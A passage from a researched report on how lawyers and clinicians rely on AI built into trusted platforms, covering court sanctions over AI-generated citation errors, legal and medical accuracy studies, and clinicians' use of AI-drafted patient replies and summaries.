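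All three companies had made specific claims that an investigator could compare with evidence. A slogan such as "Fiduciary-Grade AI" is much harder to check, so the vaguest claims may be the safest for a vendor to make. Buyers therefore can't assume a claim is sound just because no regulator has objected to it.

### How much extra trust the tests justify

The 2024 legal results show that the effect of extra reliance depends on the product. In the invented example given earlier, people accepted 60% of the embedded AI's wrong outputs and 40% of the chatbot's. If those rates applied to the hallucination rates that Magesh and colleagues measured, users would accept about 17 hallucinated answers out of every 100 from GPT-4, 10 from Lexis+ AI and 20 from Westlaw. The same extra reliance would leave Lexis+ AI's users better off than GPT-4's and Westlaw's users worse off, even though both platforms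 had an old and respected name.

Which tool is better also depends on the task. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education center and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. The evidence broadly supports dividing the work along these lines. Specialist tools have done best at finding good sources and, on NOHARM, at avoiding severe omissions, but they have not consistently led in answering questions correctly.

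The test results may also be out of date. The NYU team tested OpenEvidence in September 2025 and February 2026, Feng and colleagues tested the June 2026 version, and by September the company had released three new models. The general models have changed just as quickly. Only the NYU study, of the three, has a published result for UpToDate Expert AI, the medical product here that most resembles embedded AI, and that result was poor. None of the three studies tested the AI that Epic builds into health records.

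An employer can fill some of this gap by running its own test. It could collect real questions from its staff, put them to both products on the same day, remove the product names from the answers and have experts mark each answer right or wrong. Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one takes about 435 questions per product at the usual statistical standards, or somewhat fewer when both products answer the same questions. Marking that many answers would take experts a lot of time, and the employer would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever the vendor changed the model.

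## What lawyers do with AI inside legal research platforms

Accuracy tests measure how often the AI's answers are wrong, but not how often lawyers accept the wrong ones. Most of the public evidence on that comes from court orders against lawyers who included wrong answers in their filings. There is also a randomized trial, but its participants were law students.

### A brief drafted in CoCounsel

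The best-documented case is *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided on April 3, 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case, and the trial judge had increased his offense level for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed the increase.

Howe had a staff member upload documents from the trial court to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which produced a first draft of the brief. He then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file and filed the result. He repeated the process for the reply brief. His office had acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, and he told the court he had never used it this way for an appeal before.

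The judges first became suspicious because the brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results." They then found three quotations in the brief that did not appear in the sources it cited. The sources themselves were real, consisting of the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines and two earlier Sixth Circuit decisions. The judges could not find similar wording in any other relevant authority, so a citation mix-up seemed unlikely.

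The brief also misstated both decisions. It claimed that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It also claimed that in *United States v. Anthony* there was no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, but that defendant had conceded the point, and the court had ruled for him on a question of counting unrelated to Farris's appeal.

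Howe admitted that the AI had produced the quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. He had never been disciplined in 40 years of practice. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

A lawyer can spend six hours improving an argument without opening the cases it rests on. A usage log would still have made Howe look careful, because it would have recorded six hours of work on the draft.

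The judges warned lawyers to learn the weaknesses of AI tools "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." They were clearly worried about trust transfer, but they did not find that Howe had relied on CoCounsel because of Westlaw's name. He said only that he was unfamiliar with the program, and he might have treated a draft from ChatGPT the same way. It is also unclear from the opinion whether the feature that wrote the draft had searched Westlaw's database of cases, though a lawyer could easily assume that it had.

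### Relying on the colleague who used the AI

In two other cases, lawyers signed or passed on AI-assisted research because they trusted the person who sent it.

In *Lifetime Well LLC v. Ibspot.com Inc*, Judge Kearney (2026) dealt with a motion in a Philadelphia federal court that contained at least eight defective citations. A New York lawyer had three business days to file the motion. She gave research to a new law clerk, a recent law graduate, and asked the clerk to double-check the citations. Neither she nor the Philadelphia lawyer who signed the motion with her checked them.

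The New York lawyer swore that the clerk had used Lexis+ AI and Protégé, both LexisNexis products, as the "primary" research tools. Some of the eight authorities did not support the point, some came from the wrong jurisdiction, and some were misquoted. The judge referred to "fake opinions," but the Philadelphia lawyer said the cases were real and the motion had misused or misquoted them.

The opposing side pointed out one false quotation. On the same day, the New York firm discovered that the clerk had used AI without permission in two other cases, but nobody checked this motion. The firm filed another brief a week later. The judge, whose staff had found other errors, then ordered the lawyers to explain them. He fined the New York lawyer $4,000. He also noted that, even after his order, she described running the clerk's explanations through AI detectors but did not mention reading the cases.

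The other case, *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), was an insurance dispute in Los Angeles. A senior lawyer who was busy preparing for another trial used CoCounsel, Google's Gemini and Westlaw's AI to help produce an outline. He emailed it to lawyers at a second firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning the AI, and they worked it into a ten-page brief. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

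As a safeguard against this, K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel and similar tools until they had completed training on them. The two K&L Gates lawyers on the brief had no access, but they received the AI's research anyway, as a colleague's outline. One of the two swore that he had not doubted the citations because he had long worked with the sender and the sender's firm. The sender had learned about CoCounsel at his firm's training session and already knew of the California bar's guidance on checking AI output.

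The court had appointed a retired judge as special master to handle this part of the dispute. He told the lawyers that he could not verify two of the authorities they cited. They fixed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other errors still in it. He threw out the brief and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

### Which tool made the errors

The lawyer in *Lacey* swore he did not know whether one of the tools had given him false information or he had miscopied his research. The special master blamed AI but did not determine which of the three products was at fault.

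Even less is known about the source of the errors in *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case against the chief executive of MyPillow. Judge Wang (2025) found nearly thirty defective citations in one brief, some of them to cases that did not exist. The lead lawyer told her he had written a draft and then "ran it through AI." He named seven AI tools he used in his practice, including Westlaw's AI, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but this was not a list of the tools he had used on the brief. He later told the ABA Journal that he had no idea how the false citations got in.

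The lead lawyer's co-counsel ran a Westlaw citation report on a draft of the brief the day before filing. The lead lawyer told ABA Journal that the report showed the citations had been checked. But that draft contained three nonexistent cases, and whether or not the report flagged them, all three were still in the brief they filed.

The judge imposed two fines of $3,000. In March 2026, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) published her order asking the lawyers to explain a new mistake. They had described a real decision as binding authority from the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court above hers, when it was not. The lead lawyer replied that he had checked the citations and had used no AI for legal research other than Westlaw's. The mistake may have come from that AI or from the lawyer himself.

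| Case | AI tools named | What was wrong | What is known about the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farris* | CoCounsel | Three false quotations and two misstated decisions, all from real sources | The lawyer admitted that the errors came from the AI's draft |
| *Lifetime Well* | Lexis+ AI and Protégé, as "primary" tools | At least eight citations that were unsupported, misquoted or from the wrong jurisdiction | The clerk's account, passed on by the employer; the court did not test it |
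| *Lacey* | CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI, Gemini | About nine of 27 citations, including at least two invented cases | Unknown which tool erred, or whether the lawyer miscopied |
| *Coomer* (2025 brief) | Westlaw's AI and six others, as tools the lawyer used in general | Nearly thirty citations, including invented cases | Unknown |

Only *Farris* connects specific errors to a single embedded product with much confidence, but the court relied on the lawyer's account and the file name and did not test CoCounsel.

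### Why court cases cannot give a rate

Courts see only the AI errors that lawyers file, and they penalize lawyers only for the errors somebody notices. Errors that lawyers catch before filing leave no public record.

There is no count of how many briefs lawyers prepare with each product, so if CoCounsel appeared in twice as many orders next year, the reason could be that twice as many lawyers were using it. The names of the tools also come mostly from lawyers trying to limit their punishment. A lawyer who used both Westlaw's AI and a free chatbot might prefer to mention Westlaw.

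Whether anyone catches citation errors depends on who reads the brief and how closely. In *Lifetime Well*, the opposing lawyers reported one false quotation, while the judge's staff found eight defective citations. The special master in *Lacey* found the false authorities persuasive enough to look up, and he wrote that he had almost included them in an order.

Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. An invented case doesn't appear when anyone searches for it. A reader has to open the case and search for the words to catch a false quotation, and usually has to read and understand the whole decision to catch a misstatement of it.

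The table uses a hypothetical example to show how this can distort the court record. In the example, courts catch half of the made-up cases that lawyers file but only a tenth of the misstated ones.

| Per 1,000 citations | Chatbot | Platform's AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 100 | 10 |
| Real cases misstated | 50 | 50 |
| All bad citations | 150 | 60 |
| Caught by courts if lawyers file everything | 55 | 10 |
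| Left if lawyers first confirm that every case exists | 50 | 50 |

The chatbot makes two and a half times as many errors as the platform's AI, but courts catch five and a half times as many of its errors. Someone who judged the two tools by court orders would overestimate how much more accurate the platform's AI is.

### Whether embedding makes errors harder to catch

The last row of the table suggests another problem. Lawyers who check nothing file far fewer bad citations with the platform's AI, but those who confirm only that each case exists file 50 with either tool. That check removes two-thirds of the chatbot's errors but only a sixth of the platform's. If embedded AI's errors are mostly wrong descriptions of real cases, the check that lawyers learned from stories about ChatGPT will no longer protect them well.

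Such a shift is plausible, since retrieval prevents invented cases better than it prevents misread ones. The four cases fit this pattern. In *Farris* and *Lifetime Well*, where the lawyers named only platform tools, the sources were apparently real. The invented cases were in *Lacey* and *Coomer*, where the lawyers also used general chatbots.

But four cases are too few to establish a pattern, particularly when nobody knows which tool made the errors in two of them. The 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues, which the Sixth Circuit's judges cited, don't settle the matter either. *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (LLRX, 2026) points out that those tests covered older products than CoCounsel or Protégé. A better test would ask current embedded tools and current chatbots the same questions and count each type of error separately.

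The effect of any shift on lawyers will depend on their habits. False quotations are a middle case, since software can automatically compare a quotation with its source. Anyone who had opened *Washington* to look for Howe's quotation would also have had a good chance of noticing that the court upheld the increase.

Invented cases remain a problem. On November 24, 2026, the Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

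### A randomized trial with law students

A trial avoids some of these problems because researchers see all of the finished work, including work without errors. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) had law students complete six legal tasks with Vincent AI, o1-preview or no AI. Vincent AI, a legal assistant from the research company vLex, retrieves legal sources before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early general-purpose "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it replies.

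The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), describes the design. The researchers randomly divided second- and third-year students into three groups and rotated the tools so that the groups worked under different conditions on each task. Each student did two tasks with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism, and the students reported how long they had taken. The researchers planned for 153 participants, but *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, Law360's 2025 article on the working paper, reported 127.

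Both tools significantly improved the quality of the students' work. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains of 50% to 130%. The gains were especially large in complex tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analyzing a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit.

The researchers defined productivity as the quality score divided by the minutes spent, so a large gain can come mostly from speed. Suppose a student scores 5 after 100 minutes without AI, and 5.5 after 60 minutes with it. Productivity rises by 83%, although quality rises by only 10%. The students also estimated their own times.

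The tools differed more in the hallucinations left in the finished work. The earlier working paper, also called *AI-Powered Lawyering*, reports that students who used Vincent AI left about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI, while students who used o1-preview left somewhat more. But using o1-preview improved the depth of the students' analysis.

This result is encouraging for specialist tools, but it does not show that the students checked Vincent AI's answers more carefully. If Vincent AI made very few mistakes, students could have accepted all its answers and still handed in clean work. To rule that out, researchers would need to record the answers each student received or deliberately plant errors in them.

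The average quality score could also hide a serious error. If a memo scores 6 on four criteria but only 2 on accuracy because of a false citation, its average is still 5.2. A professor might consider that good work even though a judge might fine a lawyer for filing the memo.

The trial does not isolate the effect of placement either. The two tools had different underlying models (Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o), sources and interfaces. The students also had little chance to develop the trust that a practicing lawyer may have built in a research platform over years. They worked in October and November 2024, with tools that are now old.

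Funding is less of a concern. Schwarcz and colleagues report that two law firms and the universities' law schools paid for the work, while OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their products but no money.

A newer trial, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), tested an assistant built only for reviewing requests for default judgments in debt-collection cases, where a court may rule against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The assistant highlights passages and cites its sources, and users worked faster and more accurately with it. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, in which 206 law students read legal complaints with different kinds of AI help. Highlighting cut reading time by 30% with no measurable loss of quality, but summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

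Neither experiment compared a trusted platform with a chatbot, but the results suggest that the form of the AI's output may matter as much as the name on the product. A reader who follows a highlight is already looking at the original text, while a reader of a summary has to decide whether to go back to it.

### How much checking the rules require

Lawyers also take their standards from professional bodies, and the most influential American guidance allows less checking for some tools. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) advises that a generative AI tool designed for legal practice, or one that performs a discrete legal task such as generating ideas, "may require less independent verification or ..." particularly if the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

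It makes sense for the amount of checking to depend on the tool and the task. Checking takes time that clients pay for, and a more accurate tool needs less of it. A list of possible arguments also needs less checking than a list of citations, because the lawyer will research the promising arguments anyway. The problem is that, under the opinion, a tool's purpose and the lawyer's own experience count as evidence of accuracy.

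National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) argues that neither a tool's design for legal work nor a lawyer's experience with it justifies less checking of legal research. The ABA's opinion itself cites the finding by Magesh and colleagues that legal tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. It also calls generative AI "a rapidly moving target," so a lawyer's experience with last month's version may not apply to this month's. Mississippi's bar nevertheless copied the ABA's passage on reduced checking word for word and told lawyers to "trust but verify."

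Experience is weak evidence of a tool's accuracy, even when the tool stays the same. A lawyer who has used it fifty times without noticing an error may not have checked for any. If the lawyer had carefully checked fifty randomly chosen citations and found them all correct, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. At that rate, a brief with 27 citations, like the one in *Lacey*, would contain one or two bad ones on average. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1%, the lawyer would need to check about 300 citations without finding an error.

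The same arithmetic applies to the opinion's example of contract review. The opinion suggests that a lawyer who has to summarize many long contracts could test the AI on a smaller set and, if those summaries are accurate, may not need to review all the rest by hand. After 30 accurate summaries, the error rate could still be nearly 10%, which would mean almost 100 faulty summaries in 1,000 contracts. That might be acceptable for deciding which contracts to read first, but not for confirming that none contains a particular clause.

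For court filings, judges have set a stricter standard than the ABA's wording suggests. The Sixth Circuit's judges cited Opinion 512 on the risks of AI, but they told lawyers to "carefully examine the accuracy of every citation" and made no exception for legal products. ABA opinions are advisory, so a lawyer who checked less because the tool came from Westlaw could not count on Opinion 512 as a defense. Howe would have had trouble using that defense anyway because, although CoCounsel was built for law, he had no experience using it for an appeal.

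## What clinicians do with AI inside health record systems

Hospitals have fuller records than courts do, because health record systems log what clinicians do with all AI drafts, including the ones they ignore. Researchers have also planted errors in drafts to see whether physicians catch them. The results seem at first to conflict, because clinicians ignored most drafts in live use but let most planted errors through in a simulation.

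### How a drafted reply reaches the physician

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how software drafted replies to patients' portal messages at Stanford in the summer of 2023. Stanford passed each message to Epic, which used a cheap model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to sort it into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. GPT-4 then wrote the draft, following instructions specific to that category. It also received basic facts such as the patient's age and allergies, and the note from the last clinic visit. It did not receive older notes, so it could easily miss something that a physician who knew the patient would remember.

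At UC San Diego, one of the first hospitals to try the feature, an AI-generated draft reply to a patient's message usually appeared in under a minute. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* that the physician saw the draft beside the patient's message, with one button to start with the draft and another to start a blank reply. By default, the reply included a statement to the patient that the physician had "reviewed and edited" the text, which the software could add whether or not it was true.

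### Planted errors that physicians missed

In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani describe an experiment that they and their colleagues published in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third understated the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's illness to a stomach bug and missed the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

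On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that five of the 20 (25%) caught the ketoacidosis. Published summaries give only a range for the other three errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with each error, so 25% to 35% caught it. The overall average implies that close to 35% caught each of the other three. With so few physicians, the true rate for the ketoacidosis could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, so the results don't show which kind of error is hardest to catch.

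Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft unchanged. Since 13 to 15 let each error through, between four and eight edited the draft but left the mistake in. A usage log would record those drafts only as edited.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 90% of the physicians agreed afterwards that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use, and 70% that they were accurate. A few physicians apparently considered the drafts trustworthy without considering them accurate.

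Because all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, we can't tell how many of their errors came from relying on the AI. A physician who had not kept up with the vaccination guidance would have given outdated advice anyway. The error about the sick child is harder to explain this way, because a physician with no draft would have had to think of a diagnosis instead of approving one. Biro and Ratwani mention that "functional fixedness" may be involved, meaning that people who already have a plausible answer find it harder to think of another.

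The experiment shows that physicians can miss serious errors in drafts, but none of them used a standalone chatbot, so it does not show whether embedding the AI makes them miss more.

Detection rates in real practice could be lower, because four faulty drafts in 18 is a high error rate and people who see fewer errors may check less. They could also be higher, because no real patient could be harmed in the study and some physicians would surely have taken more care with a real child.

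### Most drafts go unused

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found seven studies of AI-drafted replies in live use, all in Epic with GPT-4. The table shows the four that measured use or time, and a later study of audit logs from New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The figures for the Afshar and English studies come from the review.

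| Study | Clinicians | Share of drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues, Stanford | 162 | 20% | No significant change |
| Tai-Seale and colleagues, UC San Diego | 52, plus 70 controls | – | Reading took 22% longer, writing did not change |
| Afshar and colleagues | 27 physicians, later joined by 17 nurses | 17.5%, later 35.8% | – |
| English and colleagues | 119 | 12% | – |
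| New York audit logs | 75 | 19.4% | Replies went out about 7% sooner |

"Used" here means roughly that the clinician chose to start from the draft, even if they edited it before sending. In the Afshar study, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

Even these low figures may overstate how often clinicians use the drafts. Stanford's 20% is an average across clinicians, so someone who answered five messages counts as much as someone who answered 500. Overall, clinicians used about one in seven of the 9,621 drafts available when they replied. In New York, the software wrote drafts for every message, but 80% of the messages got no reply. The 19.4% presumably refers to messages that got a reply. If so, clinicians used about 39 of every 1,000 drafts the software produced.

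Use also varies widely by job. In primary care at Stanford, physicians and other prescribing clinicians used 15% of their drafts, while clinical pharmacists used 44%. In the Afshar study, use doubled after nurses joined, and their arrival may explain the rise better than any improvement in the drafts. But Stanford's four primary care nurses used only 11% of theirs, so nurses aren't always frequent users. The kind of message may matter more than the profession. A pharmacist who mostly answers refill questions probably gets more drafts that need little change.

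AI drafts did not clearly save time, though clinicians often felt that they helped. In surveys, 73 Stanford clinicians rated their mental workload at 61 out of 100 before the pilot and 47 after it. The pilot had no control group, and fewer than half of the participants completed both surveys, so part of the drop may have other causes. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a small saving in New York of about 20 seconds per response.

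The best-controlled result comes from San Diego, where Tai-Seale and colleagues turned on AI-drafted replies for one randomly chosen group three weeks before another. In the first group, the median time between opening a message and starting a reply rose from 26 seconds to 31. The example drafts that the researchers published were 103 and 160 words long, too long to read in the extra five seconds. Many physicians probably decided whether to use a draft after only glancing at it, although those who used it could still read it properly while editing.

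In these results, clinicians wrote their own reply most of the time, even though Epic automatically showed them a finished draft. This is evidence against a simple version of trust transfer, in which clinicians accept whatever appears inside software they already use.

Most of these figures, however, come from 2023 and 2024, when the feature was a pilot for volunteers or selected departments. It has since reached many more hospitals, and Epic may have changed the model more than once, so current use could be much higher.

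### Why clinicians write their own replies

A clinician may discard a draft because they found an error in it, or for other reasons, such as the amount of editing it would need. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) examined this editing by comparing AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. They trained a language model to match each sentence of the clinician's reply to content in the draft. Sentences without a match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and unmatched parts of the draft counted as text to delete.

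The best commercial model in the test was Gemini 2.5 Pro, given instructions that described what a good reply covers. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combined these figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpreted as a 26% reduction in editing. That interpretation is generous, because a clinician using the draft would still have to write 57% of the reply and would also have to delete 80% of the draft, a step that starting from a blank page doesn't require.

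When the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was 0.24, meaning a colleague's reply would need about as much editing as the best model's. Low use is therefore poor evidence that the drafts are bad, since two competent clinicians may want to tell the same patient different things.

The drafts also asked about symptoms less often and offered medical assessments more often than clinicians did, which affects safety. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers did so in 2% of drafts when given no special instructions. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained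 of constant nausea. The AI suggested that the medication might call for some adjustment to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

This study helps explain why clinicians might reject AI-drafted replies, but it does not report how often they do. The hospital was not using AI drafts for live messages, and the researchers did not measure how long editing took. Dartmouth's article describes it as the first large study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies, based on 146,000 conversations. About 144,000 of those were used for training, and each test set contained between 100 and 300 messages.

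Caution built into the software may also make drafts less useful. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, a 2024 study from NYU Langone, notes that the model's guardrails, which are meant to reduce hallucinations and automation bias, limit how confidently it gives medical information. These limits may explain why physicians more often found the drafts unhelpful or irrelevant.

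### How low use and poor checking fit together

The live pilots measured whether clinicians chose to start from the draft. In the planted-error experiment, researchers asked physicians to work from the drafts and measured whether they corrected the errors. These are separate decisions, so a clinician who rejects four drafts in five can still miss errors in the fifth.

Rejecting drafts removes some errors, but probably not the most dangerous ones. A physician can see at a glance that a draft is too long or does not answer the question. The ketoacidosis draft would have passed that check because it was a sensible reply about stomach bugs.

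The invented figures below show how low use protects patients from errors that clinicians miss. In this example, clinicians are as likely to use a faulty draft as a good one, and they miss two-thirds of the errors in the drafts they use.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Drafts with a serious error | Share of drafts used | Faulty drafts used | Errors sent to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilot | 50 | 20% | 10 | About 7 |
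| Better drafts, same use | 25 | 20% | 5 | About 3 |
| Better drafts, used more | 25 | 60% | 15 | 10 |

In the last row, the drafts contain half as many errors as in the early pilot, but more errors reach patients because clinicians use three times as many drafts. The feature may still be worth using, since clinicians also make mistakes in their own replies, which the table leaves out. But a hospital that found no harm in its pilot cannot assume that the feature will stay safe as clinicians use it more. It would have to measure how well they check the drafts they use, because low usage in the pilot could have hidden poor checking.

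### Whether a draft changes what the physician writes

A draft can influence a reply even when it contains no clear error. A 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* used questions from 100 simulated cancer patients to compare replies that physicians wrote unaided with replies they produced by editing GPT-4's drafts. According to Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, the content of the unaided replies differed significantly from that of both the drafts and the edited replies. The edited replies resembled the drafts more than they resembled the unaided replies.

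Researchers call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. Hu and colleagues explain in their review that GPT-4's drafts contained more patient education and fewer direct instructions than the physicians' own replies. This could help a patient who wants to understand a side effect, but a longer explanation with a weaker instruction could be dangerous for someone who needs to go to the emergency room right away.

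The researchers judged that 58% of the drafts were safe to send without editing and that 7.7% would have put the patient at risk. The errors tended to come from misjudging urgency, not from getting medical facts wrong. Two of the four errors in the MedStar experiment were also misjudgments of urgency. They suggest a limit to source links, because a physician can check a dose against the record but can't look up how soon the patient needs to be seen.

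Examples from San Diego show that physicians in live use can keep the wording of an AI draft without adopting its medical judgment. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the friendly opening sentence, but wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. In another reply, the physician kept the good wishes for a holiday in Thailand but replaced the AI's offer to prescribe a new dose with a question about side effects. The researchers chose these examples for illustration, so they don't show how often physicians make such changes.

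The cancer study comes closer than the MedStar experiment to isolating the AI's effect, because it included replies written without AI. But it was a simulation with an old model and only six radiation oncologists. It also had no group using standalone AI, so we can't tell whether a draft pasted from ChatGPT would cause the same anchoring.

### Hospital summaries at NYU Langone

Drafted replies are short, and the physician can check them against the patient's question on the screen. A summary of a hospital stay is harder to check because it condenses days of notes. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested a tool in Epic that drafts the "hospital course," the part of a discharge summary that describes the stay for the next doctor.

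The researchers randomly selected 100 patients who had spent four to eight days in the hospital in December 2023. Each patient had two summaries, the original by the physicians and a new one by the AI. Ten residents (doctors in training) edited the summaries to meet a common standard. For each patient, a resident had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit a summary, without being told whether a person or the AI had written it. Eight senior physicians then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing which was which.

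| | AI's summary | Physicians' summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the text that residents edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Average change in meaning, as estimated by software | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Comparisons in which the edited version had fewer false statements | 19 of 200 | 52 of 200 |

In the other 129 comparisons, the senior physicians saw no difference in false statements. When they preferred the physicians' version on this measure, they usually called it only slightly better. They rated the AI's version as more complete, and overall quality did not differ significantly.

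Small and colleagues conclude that the residents edited the AI's drafts less because those drafts were better. That is plausible, since many of the originals left out parts of the story that the standard required. But the residents may have edited less because the AI's text looked finished. The ratings for false statements fit this second explanation, and both could be true.

The study can't show how many errors the residents caught, because nobody counted the false statements before the editing began. If the AI's drafts started with ten false statements and the physicians' with five, and the residents removed half of each, the AI's versions would still have more errors even though the residents had checked both equally well.

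The residents were blinded to which summaries came from Epic's AI, so the Epic name could not have made them less careful unless they recognized the AI's style. If they did check the AI's summaries less closely, the text itself must have been the cause. In that case, changing the label or adding a warning about AI might not help much, and the same lapse could happen with a chatbot's summary.

Some of the errors arose because the tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could not take in a whole hospital stay at once. It first summarized each note and then summarized the summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Epic no longer needs this design because newer models can read more at once, and Epic and NYU have since added links from the facts in a draft to the original notes. The three-minute limit may also have let more errors through than a normal working day would, although many residents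 write discharge summaries in a hurry.

Biro and Ratwani report a second study that suggests three minutes is not long. Two pairs of people acted out 11 scripted visits while two AI scribes, programs that write a clinical note from the conversation, took notes. The physicians took almost four and a half minutes on average to correct each of the 44 notes, which contained 127 errors in all. The most common error was leaving out something the patient or doctor had said. Physicians at UC San Diego Health also reported omissions in Epic's chart summaries. The physicians correcting the scribes' notes had just taken part in the conversation, an advantage that a resident taking over a patient on the day of discharge lacks.

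### The same messages, inside and outside Epic's tool

*Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, comes closest to comparing embedded AI with an alternative. It used 51 messages that patients had sent to the radiation oncology department in early 2026 to compare Epic's draft replies with drafts from two systems that the hospital ran itself. Both systems used the same Google model to find relevant information in the patient's records, but GPT-4.1 wrote the replies in one and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them in the other.

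Six clinicians rated all three drafts for each message without knowing where they came from.

| | Epic's draft | Hospital's GPT-4.1 | Hospital's Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, 1 to 5 | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.39 |
| Editing needed, 1 (none) to 4 (major) | 2.38 | 1.46 | 1.41 |

The clinicians thought that about 28% of Epic's drafts needed no editing, compared with about 70% of the hospital's. Some commented that Epic's drafts offered reassurance without answering the question. The two sets of drafts differed most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness.

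If clinicians relied on AI mainly because of where it appears, they might use Epic's weaker drafts anyway and never see the better ones. The study can't test this, because nobody sent any of the replies and the clinicians rated all three drafts in the same survey form. The hospital's systems also used different models and instructions from Epic's, and they could search both Epic's records and a separate radiation oncology database. Cao and colleagues say they could not separate the effects of these differences. They also left out simple administrative requests, on which Epic's drafts might have done better.

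Even the better drafts were sometimes unsafe. For one patient with prostate cancer, all three systems wrongly recommended repeating a blood test every six months. One of Gemini's drafts mentioned a medication not in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test, the standard blood test for prostate cancer. The researchers did not count errors systematically, so we can't tell from these examples which system made the most. But if clinicians think 70% of drafts need no editing, they will probably send many of them with little checking.

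No known trial from 2026 gave clinicians the same model, with the same access to the record, both as a drafting tool in Epic and as a chatbot in a separate window.

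## What users of tax and financial software do with built-in AI

An experiment in finance comes closer to this comparison because researchers tested the same chatbot under a neutral label and under a bank's label. But the participants were consumers, and wrong answers are dangerous to consumers and professionals for different reasons.

Suppose an employee who works from home asks the assistant in her tax software whether she can deduct her 200-square-foot office. It tells her to claim $1,000, at $5 per square foot. That rule applies only to the self-employed, and her correct federal deduction is zero. Few employees know this, and nothing on her screen contradicts the answer, so she has little to judge it by except how it sounds and the software's brand. At a 22% tax rate she would underpay by $220, and she might never find out.

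A financial analyst who gets a wrong revenue figure from an AI has a better chance of catching the error, since the company's filing may be one click away. But the analyst may not open the filing, or may find that the figure matches it but is the wrong one to use.

### Tests of the tax assistants

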